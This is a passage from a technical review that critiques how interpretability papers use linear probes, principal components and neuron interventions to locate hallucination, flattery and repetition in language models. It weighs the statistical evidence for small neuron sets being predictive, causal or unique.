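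Li and colleagues also ran PCA on the differences between the class averages, and the first component explained 68% to 97% of the variance, depending on the model. The trained probes had an average absolute cosine below 0.06 in all five models. The highest single value was 0.25, although a summary in the same paper puts every cosine below 0.16. They conclude that the contrasts share a signal that the prompt has been modified, and that each probe isolates its own direction within this shared structure.

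The first part of that explanation is doubtful. Both prompts in a pair contain an added framing, so a signal that merely marked a prompt as modified should largely cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The high explained variance may also have a simpler cause, which is that the difference vectors have unequal lengths. PCA is run on only six difference vectors, one per contrast. If one is five times as long as each of the others, the first component explains about 83% of the variance even when all six are at right angles to each other. Scaling the vectors to equal length before running PCA would remove this effect.

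Near-orthogonality doesn't show that the probes detect independent things either. If two probes each have a cosine of 0.2 with the same underlying direction and are otherwise unrelated noise, their cosine with each other averages only $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. Such noise is likely when a probe has thousands of weights and 320 training examples. Each probe also comes from the layer where it was most accurate, so some of the cosines compare directions from different layers.

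Training two probes for the same contrast on separate halves of the data would show how much of this is noise. If the two probes had a cosine of 0.9 with each other, a cosine of 0.05 between probes for different contrasts would be evidence that the contrasts are independent. If the two probes also had a cosine near 0.05, we couldn't tell from the low values whether the contrasts are independent.

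Braun (2025) gives another reason for caution in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Different kinds of training prompts produced mean-difference vectors with distinct directions for the same behaviour, but adding these vectors to a model's activations changed its behaviour about equally well.

### Probes that put their weight on quiet components

A probe can also miss a high-variance component because it has put its weight on very quiet ones. Emneby and colleagues analyse this for linear regression probes, which predict a number instead of a yes-or-no label. With an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$ and $n$ examples, the weight on each component is

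$$w_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(z_i, f)}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $z_i$ is the component's score, $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance and $f$ is the number to predict. Suppose there are 8,000 examples and $f$ has a variance of 1. A component with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with $f$ gets a weight of 0.25 when there is no penalty. A component with a standard deviation of 0.01 and no true relation to $f$ still has a small covariance by chance, and dividing this by its tiny variance gives a typical weight of about 1.1. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the two weights become 0.19 and 0.0001.

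They tested this on Llama-2-7B by predicting people's birth years from the residual stream. To see whether a direction affected the model's answer, they copied the activation along it from a prompt about one person into a prompt about another. They checked whether the decade predicted for the second person moved towards the first person's decade of birth. For comparison, they trained one direction specifically to produce this shift.

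| Direction | Error of birth-year readout | Error of decade after the swap | Variance along direction | Angle to direction trained on swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| L2 penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The probe without a penalty had the lowest readout error on its training data, but swapping along its direction was no better than doing nothing. The problem showed up on held-out data, where its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the penalised probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Held-out error did not show the problem in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. The unpenalised probe still predicted held-out data better than the penalised one, although 91.5% of its squared weight lay on a single component with almost no variance and no influence on the output.

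An angle of 84.7° has a cosine of 0.09, more than seven times the average for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. So a direction can be much more aligned with a useful one than a random direction typically is, and still have almost no effect.

The useful direction also differs from the one with the most variance. The top component in Llama-2-7B has a variance of 25,570, compared with 3.8 along the penalised probe. The cosine between them can therefore be at most 0.012, because a higher one would by itself give the probe's scores more variance than they have. At 0.012, the top component would supply all the variance in the scores, so a small cosine alone doesn't show that the probe ignores that component. Emneby and colleagues report that the probe largely ignores it.

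They tested only one large language model and chose the strength of the L2 penalty based on results on the swaps, so the experiment doesn't show that a penalty chosen for accuracy would work as well. They also leave open whether the findings carry over to logistic regression. The L1 penalty in the probes used to select neurons discourages large weights on quiet neurons. After standardising, it no longer does this for single neurons, but some combinations of correlated neurons still vary very little, and a weak penalty may let the probe rely on those.

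### What high and low alignment support

If a probe's cosine with the first component is well above a suitable chance level, the probe's weights lie partly along the direction in which the activations vary most. The component may then predict the behaviour well enough to replace the probe, which is worth testing because finding the component requires no labels. Anything else that changes an input's score on the component will also tend to change the probe's score, so a researcher should check whether the component tracks length, topic or the wording of the prompt. High alignment doesn't show that the model uses the direction to produce the behaviour.

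A low cosine supports much weaker conclusions than a high one, because the component may still account for much of the variance in the probe's scores, or predict the behaviour itself. The cosine may also be low because the neurons have different scales, because the training set was small, or because the probe uses the component only to cancel noise. A low correlation between the probe's scores and the component's scores is more informative, since it shows that the component accounts for little of how the probe ranks examples in that dataset.

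Two tests avoid most of these difficulties. One measures the component's own AUROC on held-out examples. The other removes the component from the activations, retrains the probe and measures how much the probe's AUROC falls. In the answer-length example, the first principal component has an AUROC of 0.75, but a probe trained without it still separates the classes perfectly.

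## What does being chosen show about a neuron?

When an L1 probe keeps a neuron, we learn that the neuron helped one classifier predict one set of labels. Researchers often want to conclude more than that, and it helps to keep three claims apart:

- A set of neurons is predictive if a classifier can use its activity to label new examples correctly.
- It is causally effective if changing its activity changes the model's behaviour.
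- It is uniquely responsible if no other neurons would do as well. People usually mean this when they say that a behaviour is located in certain neurons.

The held-out accuracies in *H-Neurons* support the claim that the chosen neurons predict the model's behaviour, but they can't show that only these neurons are responsible for it, because several neurons may carry the same signal and the probe may keep only one.

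### Neurons that carry the same signal

When two neurons are identical, the L1 penalty is the same however a probe splits its weight between them, so the split depends on details of the solver. An L2 probe splits the weight equally.

Two neurons in a real model are rarely identical, so the L1 probe tends to keep the one that fits the training labels slightly better. With another sample, it may keep the other neuron. If a probe keeps ten neurons and each has one equally good substitute, two probes trained on separate datasets will share five neurons on average, though both can predict equally well.

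One remedy is the elastic net, which tends to keep both neurons of an interchangeable pair but selects a larger set. Another is stability selection, which repeats the L1 fit on many random subsets of the data and keeps only the neurons that appear in, say, 80% of the fits. The neurons it keeps are well supported by the data, but it can discard both members of an interchangeable pair, because each appears in only about half the fits.

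### Repeating the selection on Gemma 3 4B

In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues published a re-test of *H-Neurons* that looks for this problem. They used Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, which is the same model with further medical training. They took 2,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (questions typed into a search engine). Each probe below was trained and tested on the same question set.

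| Model | Questions | Neurons kept | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 71.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 91.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 62.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | TriviaQA | 4 | 0.735 | 65.8% |
| MedGemma 4B | BioASQ | 7 | 0.955 | 88.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | NQ-Open | 2 | 0.612 | 53.2% |

All six probes do better than guessing, which supports the claim of prediction, although only weakly on NQ-Open. The probes kept 4 to 10 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, far fewer than the 35 or so implied by the proportion that Gao and colleagues report. This range includes a repeat run on TriviaQA, which kept ten.

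Cavus and colleagues say that their results exceed the original ones on both BioASQ and TriviaQA, but both comparisons are between a gap in AUROC and a gap in accuracy. They also attribute the original gaps to a different model family, although the three figures match those in *H-Neurons* for Gemma 3 4B.

A fairer comparison uses accuracy throughout and a probe trained only on TriviaQA, like the original. The original test sets had equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers, so accuracy on them is comparable with balanced accuracy. The re-test is less accurate than the original on TriviaQA, as noted earlier, and on NQ-Open (65.3% against 70.7%), but more accurate on BioASQ (78.1% against 71.0%). The differences in labelling could explain either a drop or a rise in accuracy.

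### Five checks on a selected set

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for anyone who claims to have located a behaviour in a few neurons. Three of the checks use a single question set. The table shows which result would count as a warning and what they found in Gemma 3 4B.

| Check | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
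| Average overlap between sets chosen from resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that an L2 probe also ranks at the top | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

One of the other two checks compares interventions on the selected neurons with interventions on random neurons from the same layers. The other compares the sets chosen for different datasets and models. The thresholds are rules of thumb, as Cavus and colleagues acknowledge, so how a set misses a threshold matters more than whether it does.

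Of the 22 neurons, 19 have a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the set. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If neurons were independent and normally distributed, a neuron's best match among 348,160 others would have a correlation of about 0.45 across 100 training examples, and less across a larger sample.

A high correlation doesn't show that the partner could replace the selected neuron, though. In the earlier example of answer length, neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.98 because both track length, yet B alone carries no information about hallucination. A direct test would be to swap each selected neuron for its closest partner, retrain the probe and measure how far the AUROC falls. It would also help to know how many unselected neurons have a partner with a correlation above 0.7. If most do, 19 out of 22 is ordinary for this model.

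**Resampling.** Cavus and colleagues drew five bootstrap samples, repeated the neuron selection on each and compared every pair of the resulting sets. A bootstrap sample has as many examples as the original dataset, drawn from it at random with replacement, so it repeats some examples and omits about 37% of them. They measured the overlap between two sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

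An overlap of 0.47 between two sets of ten means they share about 6.4 neurons. Random sets of this size would almost never share even one, so the selection is far from arbitrary. But the selection is about as stable as we would expect if every selected neuron had one equally good substitute.

All the resamples come from one dataset, so a neuron with an accidental advantage in that dataset tends to keep it. If two neurons are equally good, a normal approximation gives a 2/3 chance that the same one ranks higher in two resamples. Two sets of ten would then share about 6.7 neurons, for an overlap of 0.5. With two separate datasets, the chance would be 1/2 and the overlap 0.33. The overlaps of 0.45 and 0.47 may therefore overstate how many of the same neurons would be chosen with new questions.

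A neuron can drop out of some samples because its signal is weak, not only because it has substitutes. The threshold is also harder to meet for small sets, since two sets of four that share three neurons have an overlap of only 0.6.

**L1 against L2.** Suppose ten identical neurons need a total weight of 1, and an unrelated neuron needs a weight of 0.3. An L1 probe may give one of the ten the whole weight of 1 and so rank it highest. An L2 probe gives each of the ten 0.1 and ranks the unrelated neuron highest. Such groups would produce low overlaps like those in the table, but so could differences in scale, because a neuron with small values needs a large weight, and L2's squared penalty penalizes large weights more heavily.

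### Different questions, different neurons

Cavus and colleagues compared the sets of neurons chosen for Gemma 3 4B on three datasets. The TriviaQA and BioASQ sets share four neurons, and the TriviaQA and NQ-Open sets share one. The BioASQ and NQ-Open sets share none, so no neuron appears in all three.

Sets of ten and eight neurons drawn at random from 348,160 would share 0.0002 on average, far fewer than the four shared here. But random choice is a weak baseline, because an L1 probe may select neurons with large or highly variable values whatever the label is. A stricter control would be to select neurons for an unrelated label, such as question length, and count how many of the same ones appear.

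The absence of a universal neuron is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a neuron that matters for all three question sets could easily be left out of one chosen set by chance. Even two NQ-Open sets chosen from resamples of the same data share only about 2.5 of their four neurons, an overlap of 0.45.

These probes transfer between datasets better than the selection of neurons does. BioASQ and NQ-Open have no selected neurons in common, yet the NQ-Open probe has an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, and the BioASQ probe has an AUROC of 0.646 on NQ-Open. The two datasets therefore share at least part of the signal, though each probe detects it with different neurons. The balanced accuracies are only 54% and 50%, so the probes rank new answers fairly well but need a new cut-off before anyone can use them.

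Three neurons appear in both the TriviaQA set for Gemma 3 4B and the BioASQ set for MedGemma 4B. One of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, is also in Gemma's own BioASQ set. A neuron thus seems able to keep its role through further training, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning changed the weights of their selected neurons less than those of the average neuron. Cavus and colleagues suggest switching off neuron 4146 alone as a follow-up experiment, but they haven't done it.

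### Changing the neurons' activity

Evidence that neurons are causally effective has to come from interventions. Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of their positively weighted neurons by factors from 0 to 3 while each of their six models ran. They didn't measure ordinary factual errors. Their hypothesis was that the neurons drive over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety, so they used four tests of that:

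- FalseQA asks questions that rest on a false premise. The compliance rate is the share of responses that accept the premise.
- FaithEval puts made-up information in the prompt. The rate is the share of answers that adopt it.
- The flattery test challenges the model's answer and asks whether it is sure. The rate is the share of correct answers that the model then changes to wrong ones.
- The jailbreak test wraps 390 forbidden requests in a prompt meant to get past the model's safety training. The rate is the share of harmful responses.

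Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four tests, with an average slope of 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, going from 0 to 3 raises compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. The rise wasn't always steady. In Gemma 3 4B, compliance on the flattery test rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues think this may happen because strong scaling pushes the model into states it never normally enters.

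This is reasonable evidence that changing the activity of these neurons affects compliance, but not that it does so more than changing other neurons would. Gao and colleagues compare the selected neurons with random ones when testing prediction, but they describe no such comparison for the scaling. They also conclude that simply turning the neurons up or down is not enough to control hallucination while keeping the model helpful.

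Wang and colleagues tested more models. They scaled the neurons they had selected for repetition, and separately changed activity along the principal components of the selected neurons. In this second kind of intervention, they take the activations' deviation from average, project it onto the leading components and add a multiple $\alpha$ of the projection back:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, U U^\top (x - \mu)$$

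Here $x$ holds the activations of the selected neurons, $\mu$ their averages and $U$ the leading components. With $\alpha = -1$, the operation removes all variation along those components. If the components cover 90% of the variance, as they do elsewhere in the paper, the operation is close to multiplying every selected neuron's deviation from its average by $1 + \alpha$. The two interventions therefore overlap a good deal, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests.

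Wang and colleagues found that both interventions increased repetition in every model they tested. They measured each effect by its slope, which is how much the log-odds of the behaviour rise per unit of intervention. The average slope is 0.19 for repetition and 0.12 for flattery, so one unit would raise a behaviour's probability from 50% to about 55% for repetition and 53% for flattery. The slope is positive for both behaviours in all 23 models, which would be very unlikely if the interventions had no effect, but for flattery it is 0.05 or less in eight of them.

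Increased repetition is weak evidence of a specific mechanism, because many kinds of damage can make a language model repeat itself. Wang and colleagues also track perplexity, which measures how poorly the unmodified model predicts the generated text. This helps to detect damage, but repetitive text is often easy to predict, so low perplexity doesn't rule damage out. Scaling random neurons from the same layers by the same factors would be a more direct check.

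### Would other neurons have the same effect?

Cavus and colleagues multiplied the activations of their selected neurons by 0, 1 or 2 and measured the share of correct answers on 500 questions, with five random seeds. They also included random neurons, and the last column presumably shows the result of switching off the same number of these in the same layers.

| Model and questions | Selected neurons off | Unmodified | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
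|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on TriviaQA and 0.9 on BioASQ. Switching off random neurons lowered it by 1.4 points on TriviaQA, only one point less, and raised it by 1.8 points on BioASQ, a change twice as large as the selected neurons produced. These results don't fully support Cavus and colleagues' conclusion that the selected neurons have a causal effect that random neurons don't reproduce.

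The significance tests compare the selected neurons with the unmodified model, not with the random neurons, so they can't show whether the selected neurons have more effect than random ones. They use McNemar's test, which counts only questions whose result changes between two conditions. The p-values are below 0.001 for TriviaQA and 0.026 for BioASQ. A drop of 0.9 points is only four or five answers out of 500, so the test probably pools the five runs. If the runs used the same questions, the 2,500 pairs of answers aren't independent and the true p-values are higher.

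Accuracy also fell when the neurons were off, whereas one might expect it to rise if they produced hallucinations. One possible explanation is that the neurons drive over-compliance. Without them the model would refuse more often, and the automatic judge counts a refusal as wrong. But doubling the neurons lowered accuracy too, which suggests that the interventions mildly damage the model. Counting refusals separately from false answers would help to distinguish the two explanations. Cavus and colleagues say they didn't test whether the interventions harm the model's general ability, and call this the most important follow-up.

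*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports the significance test that the re-test lacks. It covers three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of medical questions. A probe reading one layer at the first generated token predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86. Random sets of a few hundred neurons did about as well as selected sets.

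They then tried to change the answers by steering selected neurons, the first principal component, and the mean-difference direction in that layer. The controls included random neurons and unrelated directions.

Intervening on the selected neurons moved the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference of 0.0042 (95% confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). Stronger steering didn't make correct answers reliably more or less likely. Across the 16 combinations of model and question set, targeted steering never differed significantly from the controls after correction for multiple tests.

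Some of those 16 tests had little chance of finding anything. On one question set, Llama hallucinated on only 89 of 4,992 examples, so the held-out fifth contained about 18 hallucinations. The paper describes the selected neurons as those with the highest contribution scores, which aren't necessarily the ones that best predict hallucination. Steering a single layer may also be too narrow if the signal is spread over many layers.

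This result need not contradict Gao and colleagues, because the two papers measure different outcomes. Scaling neurons throughout a model may well make it more compliant without making its medical answers more accurate. Vankadaru and colleagues' findings are closer to those of the re-test. If their output measure is a probability, the confidence interval allows an advantage over random neurons of up to about one percentage point, the same as the difference on TriviaQA. Neither paper gives much reason to expect that switching off a few predictive neurons will noticeably reduce false answers.

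Their results also suggest that the selected neurons are not unique, because the neurons a researcher finds depend heavily on where and how the researcher measures them. When they ranked neurons separately at two token positions, the two top-50 lists had at most about three neurons in common. When they ranked neurons by contribution score instead of raw values, the lists shared between one and four, although probes on either input had nearly the same AUROC.

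Vankadaru and colleagues argue that the overall pattern of activity stays the same across positions even though the neurons differ. They base this on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of neurons arrange the same examples. CKA was between 0.86 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. However, they don't report CKA for random neurons. One component explains 48% to 77% of the variance in these activations, so two random sets might also match closely because both follow that component.

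### Retraining a small part of a model

A different kind of intervention changes the model's weights. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, tried to reduce flattery in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B by fine-tuning about 3% of what they call neurons:

1. They used sparse autoencoders to turn the activations in several layers into latents.
2. They trained a linear probe on the latents to tell flattering responses from others.
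3. They translated the probe's weights back into the coordinates of the vector that enters the feed-forward layer.
4. They kept the coordinates with the largest weights, up to 20% of the total absolute weight. This gave 3.2% of the coordinates in the smaller model and 2.8% in the larger one.
5. They fine-tuned only the weights attached to those coordinates and froze the rest of the model.

Each of these coordinates feeds into every hidden unit of its layer through the gate and the up-projection, and every hidden unit writes to it through the down-projection, so the coordinates aren't neurons in the sense of hidden units. Fine-tuning 3% of them slightly changes every neuron in the chosen layers, which means the experiment can't show that flattery depends on a few neurons.

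O'Brien and colleagues also repeated the procedure with an ordinary probe instead of the autoencoder. The table shows how often each model preferred the answer that agrees with the user's view over a neutral one.

| Model | Questions about | Before | Fine-tuned, with autoencoder | Fine-tuned, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Language-processing research | 91.3% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 54.0% |
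| Gemma-2-2B | Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Language-processing research | 98.6% | 83.4% | 79.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Philosophy | 98.7% | 60.8% | 69.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Politics | 74.2% | 86.1% | 92.2% |

Flattery fell sharply on the research and philosophy questions. On politics it rose in both models, although the paper's text describes a decrease. The smaller model's scores near 50% are also ambiguous, because a model that ignores the user's opinion and one that picks at random would both score about 50% on a choice between two answers. O'Brien and colleagues report no test of general ability that could distinguish the two.

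They also did not fine-tune a random 3% of the coordinates. The last two columns partly substitute for that comparison. According to the paper, the two probes give their largest weights to very different coordinates, yet the results follow the same pattern. This suggests that the choice of coordinates matters less than the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning could also teach the model a new response through weights that had little to do with its flattery before, so success would show only that changing those weights can change the response.

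### What a set is good for if it isn't unique

Researchers who look for behaviours in small sets of neurons can reply that a set doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Cavus and colleagues largely accept this. They say their results refine the original claim rather than refute it, and describe the selected neurons as a sparse sample from a larger group that carries the hallucination signal.

The reply is convincing for detection. If two neurons carry the same signal, a monitor can read either one, and its accuracy on held-out answers doesn't depend on why the probe chose that one. The main risk is that the two neurons may behave alike on the training questions but differently on new kinds of questions, where the arbitrary choice between them would affect how well the monitor works. Reading both gives some protection and takes little extra computation.

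Redundancy is more of a problem for control. Suppose later layers respond to the sum of 20 similar neurons, each contributing 1, and an L1 probe has selected two of them. Switching those two off lowers the sum from 20 to 18, so most of the signal remains. Tripling them raises the sum to 24. A selected set can therefore be large enough to strengthen a behaviour but too small to remove it. The two selected neurons do have a causal effect, but any other two of the 20 would have the same effect.

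The reply is weakest when someone inspects the selected neurons to learn what hallucination consists of. A person who looked up the passages that most activate one set of ten neurons might describe the behaviour differently from a person who looked at another set with the same AUROC. To control for this, Cavus and colleagues suggest intervening on neurons that are highly correlated with the selected ones, though they haven't yet done so. If those neurons had the same effect, the description should cover the whole correlated group.

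## When is a small set enough?

A small set of neurons is enough for detection if, on held-out examples from the setting where people will use the probe, it predicts within a stated margin of a well-tuned dense probe that reads all the neurons. For example, a team might accept a loss of 0.02 in AUROC in exchange for reading 50 neurons instead of 348,160.

The size of the test set limits how small a margin between two probes a researcher can detect. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested harassment monitors on 149 positive and 373 negative examples. At that size, an AUROC of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.03, which is wider than the margin between the two probes. Scoring both probes on the same examples and computing a confidence interval for the difference in AUROC usually helps, because many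 of the chance errors cancel.

A set can meet this definition and still be too inaccurate to use. Vankadaru and colleagues used a probe to detect medical hallucinations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with an AUROC of 0.86. At a cut-off that catches 80% of the hallucinations, only 47% of the flagged answers are hallucinated. A smaller set that matched this probe would raise about as many false alarms.

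### How accuracy grows as neurons are added

Suppose each of $m$ neurons has a gap of $d$ within-class standard deviations between its two class averages, and any two neurons have a correlation of $r$ within each class. If a probe adds them with equal weights, the gap between the class averages of the sum is $md$, and the variance of the sum is $m(1 + (m-1)r)$. The squared separation is the squared gap divided by the variance:

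$$D^2 = \frac{m d^2}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

The AUROC is $\Phi(D/\sqrt2)$, by the earlier formula for normal distributions. As $m$ grows, $D^2$ rises toward a limit of $d^2/r$, because averaging over more neurons reduces their independent noise but not the noise they share.

| Gap $d$ | Correlation $r$ | 1 neuron | 10 neurons | 50 neurons | 500 neurons | Ceiling | Neurons needed to come within 0.02 of the ceiling |
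|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 1 | 211 |

A handful of neurons is enough when each one is strong, or when the neurons are so redundant that more would add little information. With a gap of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5, four neurons predict about as well as any larger number, though no number predicts well. Small sets fail when the signal is spread across many weak, independent neurons. With a gap of 0.2 and no correlation, ten neurons reach only 0.67, while several hundred separate the classes almost perfectly.

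The ceiling applies to interchangeable neurons. A probe with unequal weights can exceed it if some neurons track the shared noise but not the behaviour, as neuron B does in the answer-length example. Real neurons also differ in how strongly they track the behaviour, so picking the strongest first tends to produce a curve that rises faster at the start and then flattens.

### Properties of text that need one neuron or a thousand

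In the 2023 experiments by Gurnee and colleagues on properties of text, most of the gain came from the first few neurons. When they chose neurons by mean difference, the average F1 across very different cases rose from 0.832 with one neuron to 0.857 with two, and the eighth neuron added only 0.003.

The number of neurons needed to detect a property depends partly on the layer. In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security". These neurons also responded to unrelated phrases, but summing the activations of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. In middle layers, they found single neurons that seem dedicated to a broad context, such as French text or code in the Go programming language.

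The effect of model size is less regular. Gurnee and colleagues reduced $k$, the number of neurons in the probe, from 256 to 1 in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In larger models, the probe needed fewer neurons to detect programming languages and facts about people. The number hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words, and for some of the simplest properties, such as capitalisation, it was lowest in the smallest models. One possible reason is that a larger model can have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and words in capitals for emphasis, while a smaller model has one neuron for all capital letters.

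A broad label can also need several neurons because it covers several narrower labels. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different sports, so detecting athletes takes one neuron per sport, even though each neuron reliably detects athletes in its own sport. Hallucination may be similar. If different neurons respond to wrong dates, wrong names and wrong places, a probe trained on a mixture of questions will need more neurons than a probe trained only on questions about dates.

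The task closest to hallucination, telling true statements from false ones, was also among those that needed the most neurons. Gurnee and colleagues expected to find a falsehood neuron, but small sets did poorly. Accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that even the 1,024-neuron probe detects the model's confusion at an unexpected word rather than falsehood itself.

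Gurnee and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict that of Gao and colleagues, who selected about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Gurnee and colleagues used older models without gates, text the models hadn't written, and neurons from one layer at a time. Gao and colleagues could choose from every layer, and neurons in different layers may share less noise.

The number of neurons needed also depends on the metric. For compound words, single neurons already had a high F1, but the logistic loss kept falling as Gurnee and colleagues added neurons, before levelling off. A set large enough to classify examples correctly may therefore be too small to give accurate probabilities.

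### Random sets that nearly match chosen ones

A random set can predict well even if most neurons carry no signal. Suppose one neuron in ten has a gap of 0.5, these neurons have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, and the rest are independent noise. With enough training data, a probe learns to ignore the noise, so its accuracy depends only on the informative neurons, which make up about a tenth of a random set.

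| Size of set | Chosen neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The advantage of choosing neurons over sampling them at random falls from 0.15 to 0.02 because 500 random neurons include about 50 informative ones. Larger random sets nearly match chosen ones when informative neurons are common and partly redundant.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* tests probes that detect grammatical sentences, comparing L1-selected neurons with the average of 30 random sets of the same size. Both kinds of set carry some signal, and the gap between them widens as the sets shrink. Probes still work well with about ten neurons, or 0.01% of the total.

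In *NeuroActiSep*, sets of up to 64 chosen neurons beat the average random set on TruthfulQA in a Mistral model. Sets of up to 128 beat it by a small amount in a Llama model, but no chosen set beats it in a Qwen model. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) ranks all 352,256 feed-forward neurons of Llama-2-7B by how well each one indicates a language skill, then trains a separate probe on each successive group of 64. Accuracy declines only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest groups beat a random baseline.

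Almost any few hundred neurons are enough for a monitor, but someone who can read only ten has to choose them carefully.

### Medical hallucinations

Vankadaru and colleagues made the most detailed comparison for hallucination, varying the number of neurons used from the best layer of each of four models. They ranked neurons by how far each one's AUROC was from 0.5. The chosen neurons outperformed random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and random sets caught up by about 300. The table gives the AUROC of each probe on about 21,000 answers to questions from four medical question sets. The last column, calculated here from the paper's counts of hallucinated and correct answers, gives the AUROC of a score that depends only on which question set an answer belongs to.

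| Model | 500 chosen neurons | 500 random neurons | L1 probe | Whole layer, L2 probe | First principal component | Question set alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.804 | 0.769 | 0.773 | 0.719 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.782 | 0.774 | 0.770 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.766 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.858 | 0.854 | 0.815 | 0.791 | 0.667 |

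With 500 neurons, choosing them with the classifier improves the AUROC by less than 0.01 in every model. Chosen and unchosen sets of this size both do better than the whole layer, and accuracy peaks between 300 and 750 neurons, then declines.

The decline probably comes from overfitting, since the whole-layer probe has to estimate 11,008 or 14,336 weights from about 17,000 training examples. The L1 probe starts from the same neurons and does better in all four models, which suggests that the whole-layer probe's L2 penalty was too weak for so many weights. A researcher who used this whole-layer probe as the benchmark would accept small sets that a better-tuned dense probe might clearly beat.

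The number of neurons the L1 probe keeps is not a good guide to how many are necessary either. Vankadaru and colleagues treat it as an estimate of that, but the probe kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, while random sets of a few hundred did about as well.

A more serious problem is that the question sets differ greatly in how often the models hallucinate. PMC-LLaMA was wrong on 75% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical board exam questions, but on only 7% in an automatically generated set based on research abstracts. A probe that only detects the style of the question can therefore score well on the combined data. For PMC-LLaMA, predicting hallucination from the question set alone gives an AUROC of 0.758, almost the same as the 0.767 from the chosen neurons.

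Results within a single question set avoid this problem. On the two sets of exam questions, probes for PMC-LLaMA reached only 0.55 and 0.56, and those for Meditron 0.58 and 0.56. Random neurons may therefore match chosen ones in these two models mostly because the probes are recognising question sets, which they could do with nearly any group of neurons. That would also explain why a single principal component came so close to 500 neurons.

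The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are better evidence. Its probes reached 0.85 and 0.78 within the two exam sets, well above chance, and predicting from the question set alone gives only 0.667 on the combined data. For this model, the 500 random neurons still come within 0.005 of the chosen ones, while the first component falls 0.07 short. Repeating the comparison within each question set would show whether random neurons do equally well when differences in style between the sets can't help.

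### Sets that are enough to produce a behaviour

Some researchers go beyond prediction and look for a circuit, a set of units that can produce a behaviour while the other units stay at their average values. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where a sentence that begins "The parents" should continue with "are", not "is".

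They didn't train a classifier on activations. For each of four sentence patterns, they took 300 pairs of sentences in which the subject was singular in one and plural in the other. They estimated how much each neuron's change in activation between the two sentences affected the model's preference for the correct verb, and kept the neurons with the largest effects. They then tested the circuit on 40 held-out pairs with two measures:

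- Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that remains when every neuron outside the circuit is at its average. If the full model prefers the correct verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8 and a model with all neurons at their averages by 0, faithfulness is 0.95.
- Completeness is the share that remains when only the circuit's neurons are at their averages. The best value is 0, which means that the other neurons can't do the job without the circuit.

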